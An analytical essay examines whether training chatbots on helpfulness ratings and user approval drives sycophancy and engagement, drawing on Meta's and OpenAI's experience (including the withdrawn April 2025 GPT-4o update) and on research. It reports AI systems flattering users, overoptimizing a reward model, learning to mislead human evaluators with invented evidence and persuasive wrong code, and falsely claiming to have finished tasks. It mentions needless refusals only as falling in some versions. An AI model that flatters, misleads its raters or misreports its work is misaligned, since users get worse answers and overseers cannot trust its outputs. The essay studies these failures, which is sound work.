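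Two smaller A/B tests come closer to isolating the effect of the training. One compared two copies of the same starting model, and the copy trained on users' recent conversations had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the copy trained on older ones. The other test changed only the reinforcement learning algorithm, and the better algorithm raised breadth by 1.52%. People seem to have used the model more when it was trained more effectively on the annotators' preferences. But neither test included a model without this training, so they don't show how much it added overall.

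This relationship did not hold for version 12. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, above the 50% to 65% typical of successful versions. A second reward model, trained on conversations from internal testing, scored them higher in only 43.7%. Version 12 had learned to score well on the first reward model in ways that didn't raise its scores on the second or appeal to users. Emoji use had also jumped in versions 11 and 12. Meta's researchers have since tried to keep reward-model win rates below 65%.

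### What a thumbs-up predicts

Meta's researchers trained models on real conversations to predict whether a user would send another message within 10 minutes and whether the user would react with a thumbs-up. In a small study, both predictions correlated highly with the scores from the annotators' reward model, and all three tended to favour the same versions of the chatbot.

This evidence that approval and engagement go together is weaker than it looks, because all three numbers are model outputs, not measurements of use. The predictions trended upward from version 7 to version 12, but version 12 failed its A/B test.

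The researchers decided against using either prediction as a reward in reinforcement learning. Users often ignored a clarifying question and reacted only to the final answer, so the thumbs-up predictor learned to favour wordy answers over questions. Users also tended to press thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so the predictor learned to favour flattery. Because thumbs-up were more common in some kinds of conversation than in others, the predictor could score a reply by the kind of conversation, such as romantic role-play, rather than by the reply's quality. It also gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns. Meta used the predictions only to help pick examples for the chatbot to imitate.

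Approval can also differ from engagement because users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation. A warm goodbye may earn a thumbs-up but no further message, so training on thumbs-up ratings would encourage goodbyes that training on continued conversation would discourage.

The main limit of Meta's evidence is that the annotators did not judge which reply was more helpful. They answered a question closer to the one BlenderBot's judges were asked, which was whom they would like to talk to. Meta's results show that a company can raise engagement by training on judgments of engagingness, but training on judgments of helpfulness might not have the same effect.

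There are signs that approval and engagement favor different responses. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics and 66.6% on a programming test, compared with 68.0% and 86.0% for the Llama model Meta had started from. Other changes would have pleased raters. Needless refusals fell from over 20% of replies to under 5% in users' conversations, and violations of a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between versions 2 and 8. Some people may have used the characters more because they worked better, but Meta did not test how much each change contributed to use.

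An earlier experiment used no judges. In 2023, Irvine and colleagues at Chai Research trained a reward model on signals collected automatically from users' behaviour, then used it to discard low-scoring replies before users saw them. In A/B tests, this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. The experiment was early evidence that openly optimizing for engagement works, but it didn't use people's approval, so it can't show whether optimizing for approval has the same effect.

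### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is more relevant to the charge, because ChatGPT is a general assistant and the update was trained partly on users' approval of its answers. A week after the release, OpenAI published a detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the internal debate in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, for which *The New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

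OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for the model, and whether users like them. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

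Engineers built many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its vaguer published account, the company lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between responses and "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, and says the people who tried the new model seemed to like it.

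OpenAI also has a team called Model Behavior that tries out each model before release, in what employees call a "vibe check". The team thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user, and set up a Slack channel to discuss this. But OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy in its release process, and it gave HH's good numbers more weight than the misgivings of a few experts.

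The company completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had decided to withdraw the update, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that employees who looked for the cause concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

This fits the third premise well, because the same version was more flattering, won more approval and brought people back more often. But HH differed from other versions in several ways, and a chatbot with a better memory might bring people back without any flattery. All the candidates in the A/B tests had scored well on intelligence, so a gap in ability probably doesn't explain why HH won, but nobody has tested HH with the flattery removed. OpenAI has not published the size of the difference in return rates, so the claim rests on what four employees told reporters.

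### Training on users' choices

The thumbs signal was new in HH, but the version OpenAI restored, called GG internally, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering.

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), published in *The Wall Street Journal* in December 2025, describes a memo in which Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The reporters explain that these signals include one-click feedback from users, as opposed to professionals' evaluations of responses. They write that relying on such feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and had also significantly raised engagement on internal dashboards that track daily active users.

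The blogger ziyunli, in notes also titled *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, quotes the *Journal*'s description of the method. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT shows users two responses and asks which they prefer. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of those choices, an approach employees called "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o that were heavily trained this way didn't improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. But the model did so well with users that engineers kept relying on their choices in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

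If the *Journal*'s account is right, it is the closest thing on record to evidence that responses people approve of also keep them coming back. OpenAI trained on users' choices, and use went up. Scores in science and reasoning barely moved, so greater ability in those subjects doesn't seem to explain why people came back. They might still have benefited in ways that such tests miss, such as through clearer writing or responses that better fit what they meant.

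A dashboard is much weaker evidence than an A/B test, though, since the number of daily users also goes up when a product gets new features or more publicity. And the choices came from users, so the *Journal* describes a problem with user feedback. It doesn't follow that contractors' ratings would have had the same effect.

### Users who disliked the flattery

The public reaction to HH seems to contradict the premise. ChatGPT's most vocal users hated the update. They mocked it by posting examples, including a reply that called a plan to sell excrement as a joke present "genius" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). At least one user, the startup founder in Noshin and colleagues' study, left for Grok. If flattery drives people away, a company that wanted engagement would try to get rid of it.

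The average return rate can rise even when most users are less satisfied, so complaints and return rates can both be accurate. Suppose 30% of users normally return the next day. A flattering update lowers that rate to 29% among the 90% of users who are put off by it, but raises it to 45% among the 10% who love it. The overall rate is then 0.9 × 29% + 0.1 × 45% = 30.6%, so the update would count as a success in an A/B test.

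The reaction when OpenAI later reduced the flattery suggests that users do differ this much. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. Some users said they felt they had lost a friend, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said the reaction showed "how polarized users can be", according to Futurism's *What Obsession?*. In a comparison by Surge AI, which sells human ratings to developers, evaluators preferred GPT-4o 48% of the time and GPT-5 43%, with 9% ties. An almost even split like that could hide a small group with a very strong preference.

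When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. If only subscribers could select it, the share was higher among people who had the choice. Most users also stay with the default model, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people would come back more often if the default flattered them.

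Nobody has published figures on how many people left ChatGPT because of the flattery or because OpenAI removed it. HH was the default for about three days and Meta's tests lasted only a week, both too short to find out whether people who at first came back for the compliments would tire of them within a month.

OpenAI's managers seem to have believed they were losing users because the chatbot was less flattering. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned of this from four employees. This is evidence of what the company wanted, but weaker evidence that people had come for the flattery.

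### Choosing a version by its return rate

Even if no one had trained HH on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the A/B test could have favoured it. Companies usually build several versions of a model and release one, so their choice of which to release can push a chatbot towards engagement even when every version was trained only on judgments of helpfulness.

Suppose a company trains five versions that raters find equally helpful. The versions vary slightly in how much they flatter, simply because the training recipes differ, and the company releases the one with the highest return rate. If flattery and return rate are normally distributed across the versions, then on average

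extra flattery in the chosen version = ρ × m

Suppose a company builds several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the highest return rate. If ρ is the correlation between flattery and return rate, and m is how far above average the highest return rate is expected to be, the chosen version is expected to be ρm more flattering than average, with everything measured in standard deviations. For five versions, m is about 1.16, so with a modest correlation of 0.3, the chosen version is about 0.35 standard deviations more flattering than average. If the company builds each new set of five versions from the last winner, with the same spread as before, the increase after five rounds is about 1.7 standard deviations.

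Nobody in this example rewards or measures flattery. It builds up because it is correlated with the measure used to decide releases. If flattery put people off, ρ would be negative and the same procedure would reduce flattery. If ρ were zero, flattery would drift at random.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness by May 2025, so it had several chances to select by engagement. Meta also selected by engagement, and even chose a training method this way, changing its reinforcement learning algorithm because the new one did better in an A/B test.

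This helps reconcile two accounts that seem to conflict. Lambert's contacts, who train models' behaviour, denied aiming for retention. They could be telling the truth about their own work while colleagues on the product side compare finished versions by how many users return. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, and that this was controversial among researchers who didn't see why it mattered. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure.

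Choosing between versions of a chatbot by how often users return is engagement optimization in the ordinary sense. It doesn't support the charge that helpfulness ratings are engagement metrics in disguise, because it would work just as well on models trained without any ratings. Critics who cite ChatGPT's A/B tests are often objecting to how OpenAI chooses what to release, and better guidelines for raters wouldn't answer that objection. It would help to stop using return rates to make that choice, or to let a failed sycophancy test block a release. OpenAI promised the latter after withdrawing HH.

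### Returning as a sign of usefulness

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three months after the update, OpenAI wrote that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because this shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. The company said that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks. It said it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that spending less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. It also argued that its interests match its users', since people whom ChatGPT helps will keep paying for it.

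A return rate, like Bing's sessions per user, can reveal that a product wastes people's time, since a user annoyed by an incomplete answer today may not come back next week.

Subscriptions also weaken the incentive to keep people talking. The company needs subscribers not to cancel, but one who sends twice as many messages pays the same flat monthly fee and costs more to serve.

But by the employees' account, the return rate, which was meant to show usefulness, rose for HH, a version that OpenAI withdrew within days because it flattered people. A return visit shows only that somebody wanted to come back. *The New York Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Some users in that period were coming back daily for hours at a time, and a return rate counts each of those days as a success.

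OpenAI's statement about time spent also doesn't address much of the critics' case, because the number of days users return is a measure of engagement, as minutes are. The company could answer the critics better by publishing how often users finish what they came to do, and whether the versions that do best on that measure are also the ones people return to. It acknowledged part of the problem in the same post, saying it was working on measures of long-term usefulness that go beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment.

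### After the arrival of advertising

Advertising could change these incentives, because a company that sells ads can earn money from each additional conversation. OpenAI announced its plans for ads in January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. The company promised that ads would not influence answers and stated, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It began testing ads in the United States in February, on the free tier and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. Free users could turn the ads off if they accepted fewer daily messages, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*.

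Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at the company, resigned that month. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that she had "deep reservations about OpenAI's strategy" but did not object to advertising itself. In an essay for *The New York Times*, she argued that OpenAI was already optimizing for daily active users, "likely by encouraging the model to be more flattering and sycophantic". *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*, which quotes the passage, shows that she based this claim on press reports, so her essay does not independently confirm what the *Times* and the *Journal* had found.

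By the end of August, OpenAI's ad revenue had quickly grown to a rate of $1 billion a year, and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is roughly a dollar a year per weekly user, so one Go subscriber pays about as much as a hundred average users bring in through ads. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue* put advertising at about 2.5% of the company's total revenue. For now, OpenAI has much more to gain from keeping subscribers than from showing ads, but the rate at which they leave "remains a challenge", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

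Some kinds of conversation also bring in little ad revenue. Ads appear mainly when a user seems ready to buy something, and OpenAI said it would keep them away from health, mental health and politics. Digiday's *In graphic detail* (2026) reports that in most campaigns advertisers pay for clicks or bid for results such as sales. A long conversation full of praise and sympathy earns little under those terms, and a click takes the user out of ChatGPT. But people used to opening ChatGPT every day will probably ask it about shopping too. New Street Research, an analyst firm cited by Digiday, expects the number of commercial chats to grow from 45.9 billion in 2026 to nearly 380 billion in 2030, which would require more users or more frequent use.

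Some of what OpenAI has done since ads began goes against the critics' predictions. In February it retired GPT-4o, the model users were most attached to, and in March it released the update that was meant to reduce teasers at the end of responses. I wouldn't expect either from a company trying to get as many messages as it can. OpenAI may not have given up much, though, since few people still used GPT-4o and the teasers annoyed many users.

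OpenAI has kept repeating its promises as its business has grown. In the autumn, Samantha Jacobson, an OpenAI advertising executive, told a conference that the company would protect consumers' trust even at the expense of revenue. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* responded by listing earlier technology companies whose pledges had not lasted, and noted that OpenAI has a target of $2.5 billion in ad revenue.

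OpenAI's advertising principles of January 2026 don't mention return rates or daily users. The company could keep ads out of every answer and never optimize for time spent, as promised, and still choose the version of ChatGPT that brings the most people back each day.

Regulators may soon ask about this. On the day OpenAI announced its $1 billion advertising figure, the European Union designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms. Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days* reports that the company has four months to comply with additional duties, including identifying and reducing risks to users' mental well-being.

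## The reply that raters judge the task, not the conversation's appeal

The evidence from ChatGPT is mostly about its users: which responses they chose, when they pressed thumbs up and how often they came back. Defenders of helpfulness ratings can accept nearly all of it and still reject the charge, because companies also train chatbots on the judgments of contractors, who compare a response with somebody else's request. Their argument goes like this:

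1. A request has a goal, such as a working program or a correct date.
2. A rater can compare a response with that goal.
3. A contractor is not the person being flattered, and gains nothing if that person comes back.
4. Written guidelines can tell the contractor to mark down padding and false agreement.
5. So training on these ratings pushes a chatbot towards what the user wanted done, whatever that does to engagement.

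Raters don't have to be perfect for this argument to hold, because random mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. The argument fails when raters consistently reward something other than progress towards the goal.

### What OpenAI asked its raters to do

Most requests seem to have a goal that a stranger can recognize. OpenAI's contractors marked the intent as unclear in only 7.9% of requests in InstructGPT's test set, though they may have misread some of the others.

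OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluation of InstructGPT show that guidelines can penalize both padding and false agreement. Raters were told to mark down "overly long or rambling answers" and answers that repeat information from the question, and to reward outputs that correct a user's false premise. For example, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should say that she didn't, and "It's not totally clear" is a bad answer.

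Raters scored each output from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the right instruction, made up facts or gave harmful advice. None of the questions was about whether they enjoyed the response or wanted to keep talking, but none was about flattery either. All 19 raters who answered a survey agreed that it was clear what they were supposed to do. Raters found that the trained models kept to explicit constraints more often than GPT-3 and made up facts less often on tasks such as summarization.

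But raters put truthfulness ahead of helpfulness only in the evaluation. Truthfulness, the rule that would do most to discourage pleasing falsehoods, had a lower priority in the comparisons that trained the reward model. For borderline cases in the evaluation, raters were told to ask themselves which output they would "rather receive from a customer assistant" who was trying to help them. That question is still about the task, but it asks raters to imagine being the customer, and customers may like an assistant who agrees with them.

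OpenAI's later rules for how its models should behave, published as the Model Spec, discourage sycophancy more explicitly, and OpenAI says it considers compliance with them when it sets rewards. But a written rule has little effect if other rewards outweigh it, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 still flattered people.

### Judges with nothing to gain

When contractors judge responses to a customer's request, the chatbot is not flattering them personally. If that makes them less swayed by flattery, users should favour agreement more than contractors do. Chatbot Arena's voters did favour agreement much more than Anthropic's raters when people made invalid moral claims, but the two groups were judging different responses, and Anthropic's raters had made up their own requests, so the chatbot was responding to them too.

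Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the set-up also affects how people see their role. Somebody voting on an open website may pick the response they like, while an annotator in a study of values may think harder about which response is right. When people made unsupported claims about themselves, the Community Alignment annotators leaned clearly against agreement (a margin of −7.7%).

Search companies have long used both clicks, which measure what users do, and paid assessors, who judge whether a page is relevant to a query. Chouldechova and Mease write in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* that assessors traditionally have no particular connection to the queries, which usually come from a random sample of the search logs. Clicks from confused users therefore don't change an assessor's grade for a bad page.

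The drawback is that strangers may not know what the searcher wanted. Chouldechova and Mease had assessors supply queries from their own recent searches, so the judgments of a query's owner can be compared with other people's. A chatbot developer could use the same design by having users and contractors judge the same pairs of responses to the users' own requests. If users chose flattering responses more often than contractors did, and independent experts sided with the contractors, that would be strong evidence for the defenders.

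A search engine, though, chooses among pages that other people wrote, while a chatbot in training writes new text and learns to produce more of whatever scores well. If search assessors are a little too impressed by official-looking pages, some of those pages will rise in the rankings. Raters with the same weakness can teach a chatbot to sound official in every response.

A company can use contractors' ratings to raise engagement even when the contractors have no personal stake in it. Meta did this by asking annotators which replies were more engaging. The question a company asks its raters may therefore matter more than whether the raters have anything to gain.

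### What held sycophancy in check

Defenders can also cite OpenAI's explanation that, in the GPT-4o update, training more on user approval helped weaken the "primary reward signal" that "had been holding sycophancy in check".

But OpenAI did not say what the primary signal was. It could have been a reward model trained on contractors' ratings, a set of automatic checks or some combination. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. It also said the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

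The restraint had not been very effective, because earlier versions of GPT-4o had flattered people too. If *The Wall Street Journal* is right about OpenAI's training on users' choices, user approval may have been weakening the restraint for some time. OpenAI's statement is good evidence that some rewards limit sycophancy better than others and that user feedback can make it worse, but it doesn't establish that the limit came from contractors' ratings.

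The defence also depends on what the user asks for, because raters can check some kinds of answers much more easily than others.

### A program that can be run

Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts invoices by due date. The goal is clear and a rater can run the program, so flattery should do very little to raise the rating. The danger is that the rater's tests will miss a mistake.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of weak tests. They trained a coding model with 7 billion parameters on problems with an average of 34 tests each, but rewarded it for passing only the two simplest. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests to check each program.

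Ten students with experience in Python then judged programs from before and after the training. They had 10 minutes for each program and could run it and write their own tests. The training barely improved the programs, but the students approved of them 14.3 percentage points more often. They accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6%.

After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to catch. Some passed every one of the three to five tests a student had written, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer helper functions, so the students had to rely on their tests. For one problem, the trained model's program misled evaluators even though it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The starting model's program passed 58.3%, but its mistake was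 easy to find.

An obvious remedy is to reward the chatbot for passing all the tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Developers can do this wherever a program can check the results, as in much of coding and mathematics.

Even so, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) warns that models may learn to lie about having finished a task, because claiming success can earn a high reward. The company tested for this by removing the images from a set of questions about images. Its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

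These failures have little to do with engagement. If a program breaks on an unusual invoice, the user may send another message or try another chatbot, but not because she enjoyed the conversation. The defenders are mostly right about code. The ratings can be wrong, but better tests would improve them without anyone measuring or discouraging engagement.

### A fact the rater cannot check

Suppose a user uploads a 40-page lease and asks whether the landlord can raise the rent next year. The goal is just as clear, but a rater with three minutes may not find the right clause.

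In a similar experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a small Llama model on questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The researchers used two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgments of answers and arguments like these. They then gave 35 evaluators the passage, the model's argument and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The evaluators earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

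Training made the model more persuasive but not more accurate. With the Chatbot Arena reward model, evaluators accepted 70.2% of wrong answers after training, up from 46.7%. With the other reward model, they accepted 65.1%, up from 41.0%, and their decisions were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the result.

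The starting model often made up irrelevant evidence or switched sides halfway through an argument. The trained model made up better evidence and argued more consistently. In a response about open-access publishing, it supported the wrong answer with an invented passage full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They read the experiment's code and found that it cut the passages off after about 480 tokens during training. GPT-4o rated some 86–88% of the shortened passages as lacking the information needed to answer the question, and a chatbot can't learn to be right without that information. The reward models received none of the passage text, so they could reward answers only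 for sounding right.

They repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena votes, but gave the full passage to both the chatbot and the reward model. They also used a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model did little better than chance, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

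Chandna and his co-authors repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not ask people to judge the new model's answers. Wen's team told them that limited information was part of the design, because human judges often have to work without all the facts. That is true of some rating jobs, but a developer would be unlikely to train a chatbot on questions it can't answer. Wen's team also didn't mention in the original paper that the passages were cut.

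The two results are compatible, and the dispute is about how often raters judge without the evidence. Training on approval made the chatbot more accurate when the reward model had access to the passage, and more convincing when it didn't. A rater can look up the date of a battle but may have no way to check a claim about a rare drug interaction, so the defence is much stronger for the first question than for the second. Developers can help by giving raters sources, more time or relevant expertise.

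Neither experiment measured engagement. A user who believes a wrong answer about her lease has no reason to ask again, so persuasive mistakes may shorten conversations. The ICLR Blogposts critique accepts that training on user feedback has led real products to mislead people, but doubts that Wen's experiment reveals much about ordinary training on annotators' ratings.

### Advice on a quarrel

The third request comes from a woman whose brother missed their mother's birthday. She called him selfish in front of the family, and she asks what she should say to him now. She may want to make up with him, to hear that she was right, or to work out what she thinks. The rater has to guess which from her side of the story alone, and has to rate the reply before knowing how the conversation with her brother goes.

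If she asks for a message that tells him off, a conscientious rater could give a sharp, well-written one a high score for following her intention. The training would then be tied to her goal, as the defenders say, and would still teach the chatbot to take her side. OpenAI's instructions also warned against bad advice, but a rater who doesn't know the family can't easily tell whether this advice is bad.

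Requests like hers were rare when OpenAI trained InstructGPT. In its test set, 3.9% of requests were for advice and 0.8% were for a moral judgment. By 2025, OpenAI was reporting that people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. The defence therefore fits the requests people made in 2022 better than the ones they make today.

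Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, start from the problem that personal advice has no correct answer to check. They had a language model consider the other people involved, in four steps:

1. The model lists people whom the user's behaviour could affect and keeps the three most relevant, who might include the brother and the mother.
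2. It writes ten possible responses, some of them from those people's points of view.
3. A frozen copy of the model decides whether each response endorses or challenges the user, then simulates whether each person, including the user, would accept or veto it.
4. The training favours responses that everybody accepts over those that somebody vetoes.

The researchers trained four small models this way. When users said they planned to do something harmful, the share of clear verdicts that endorsed the plan fell from 34.4% to 3.4%. The models sided with Reddit posters whom the community had blamed 75.0% of the time before training and 34.1% afterwards. In pairs of posts that told the two sides of a quarrel, the models cleared both parties in 62.9% of pairs before training and 26.6% afterwards.

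The training also made the main model that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied more likely to blame people whom the Reddit community had cleared. The researchers add that the simulated people may reflect the model's own stereotypes, and that Reddit's verdicts don't represent everyone's values.

Training a model to stay neutral did not solve the problem. When a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend he didn't really love, the neutral model's reply validated his feelings and did not address the cheating.

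This method reduces sycophancy without any new human ratings, but it changes the goal. The chatbot learns to give a response that the brother could accept too, even if the user asked only for help in telling him off. That may well be the better goal, but the defenders' argument ties training to what the user wanted. For advice about other people, following the user's wishes and avoiding sycophancy can be incompatible.

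### Written criteria and AI judges

Developers can also replace a rater's overall impression with a rubric, a list of written criteria for a good response. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, scores answers to realistic health questions against criteria that physicians defined. A criterion might be that the response mentions a particular warning sign, which a language model or a person with no medical training can check. OpenAI presented HealthBench as a way to evaluate models, but developers can use similar criteria as rewards in training.

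An AI judge can reward agreement if its rubric does, even though it doesn't enjoy compliments or pay for a subscription. In the training experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the rubric that Claude Opus wrote for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views" and penalized those that "challenge the user's position". A model trained towards supportiveness agreed inappropriately 6.0 percentage points more often than one trained away from it. For social harmony, the gap was 4.0 points.

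The researchers chose values likely to have this effect, so these figures don't show how often it occurs by accident. A rubric can just as easily require the chatbot to correct false claims, as OpenAI's instruction about Hillary Clinton did in 2022. Developers have to read the criteria closely, because words like "supportive" may not be as harmless as they sound.

Developers can also test for sycophancy directly. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI built new tests and trained GPT-5 on examples that would normally lead a model to agree too much. On prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure how often GPT-5 flattered people in ordinary conversations.

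OpenAI acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied. This supports the critics' claim that people approve of sycophancy, but it also shows that a company can train against it and accept some loss of approval. A developer that trains on helpfulness ratings can still avoid producing a flattering chatbot if it gives other rewards more weight.

Independent tests have found very large differences between models. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages they had designed to invite unwarranted agreement, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, before they added any information about the user. Some Claude models were near the low end of that range. Training on preferences of some kind is standard practice, so differences this large suggest that the rate depends heavily on how each company does that training.

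In the same tests, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time on average when users signalled that they did not want to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% when users seemed open to it. The tests don't show whether the models learned this from ratings or from the way people write to one another. But the gap should still worry defenders, because a user's wishes don't change whether a claim is false, and a chatbot trained purely to get the task right should correct both kinds of user about equally often.

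## What a judgment made on the spot leaves out

A rater comparing replies about the missed birthday cannot know how the brother will take the message, whatever guidelines the rater follows. User benefit, meaning a response's actual effect on the user's goals, may become clear only days or weeks later.

Even a sincere judgment of helpfulness can miss what would benefit the person. People may act on an impulse they wouldn't endorse on reflection, or reflect carefully and still be wrong about what will happen.

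### Impulse and considered wants

Suppose you absentmindedly eat nearly a whole bowl of potato chips at a party. Your host might conclude that you love chips and refill the bowl, when you were hoping somebody would move it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to explain why people spend hours on online platforms and then regret it. In the paper's model, a platform tries only to benefit its users but has to infer what they want from what they do, so any harm comes from misreading them.

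In the model, a user has two decision-makers. "System 1" acts on impulse, while "system 2" looks ahead, and system 2's preferences count as what the user really wants. After each post or video, system 1 makes the user continue to the next one with probability p, whatever system 2 prefers. Kleinberg and his co-authors call p the content's "moreishness". System 2 gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time.

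A session therefore has two parts. System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and impulse then adds another p/(1 − p). This gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the platform. If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away and the session length drops to zero. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

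| Content | q | p | Items per session | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Better | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.83 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish better content from more moreish content, because both lengthen the session from 5 items to 8. If the platform makes the content slightly more moreish than in the last row, the user abruptly quits.

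Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that is hard to put down may also be worth more. If value v rises with moreishness p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, the benefit peaks at 6 when p is 0.5 and the session lasts 6 items. But a platform that keeps raising p to lengthen sessions can push them to about 13.6 items, at which point the benefit is zero.

There is some evidence that people overuse platforms in this way. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers induced people to stay off social media. Those people seemed no less happy than before, and some seemed happier.

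A rating can carry information that session length lacks. A user who is asked whether the last video was worth watching could use system 2 and say no. A contractor who compares two responses under written guidelines, with time to think and no urge to keep chatting, probably judges much as system 2 would. A user who taps thumbs up after a compliment may be acting on impulse, like the guest who takes another chip. Under the model, then, defenders have a reason to trust contractors' ratings over user feedback, at least where impulse is the problem.

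But the model assumes that system 2 can accurately estimate what a visit to the platform will be worth, and raters lack that advantage. Nobody can tell what advice about a brother is worth until somebody has acted on it. A rating of a single response also can't show that an evening's conversation went on too long if each response was good enough on its own.

### Riskier conversations, better ratings

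Anthropic has looked for such effects in real conversations with its chatbot, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Chat logs seldom reveal what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. That potential exists when, for example, a chatbot confirms a delusion, or a user asks it to judge who is a good person or to write every message to a partner.

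They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, using a tool that gives researchers summaries so they don't have to read users' messages. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one graded the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test when there are only four levels.

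Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot could seriously distort a user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Where beliefs were at risk, the chatbot had usually validated what the user already thought and had seldom made anything up. Users tended to ask for this validation and then build on it.

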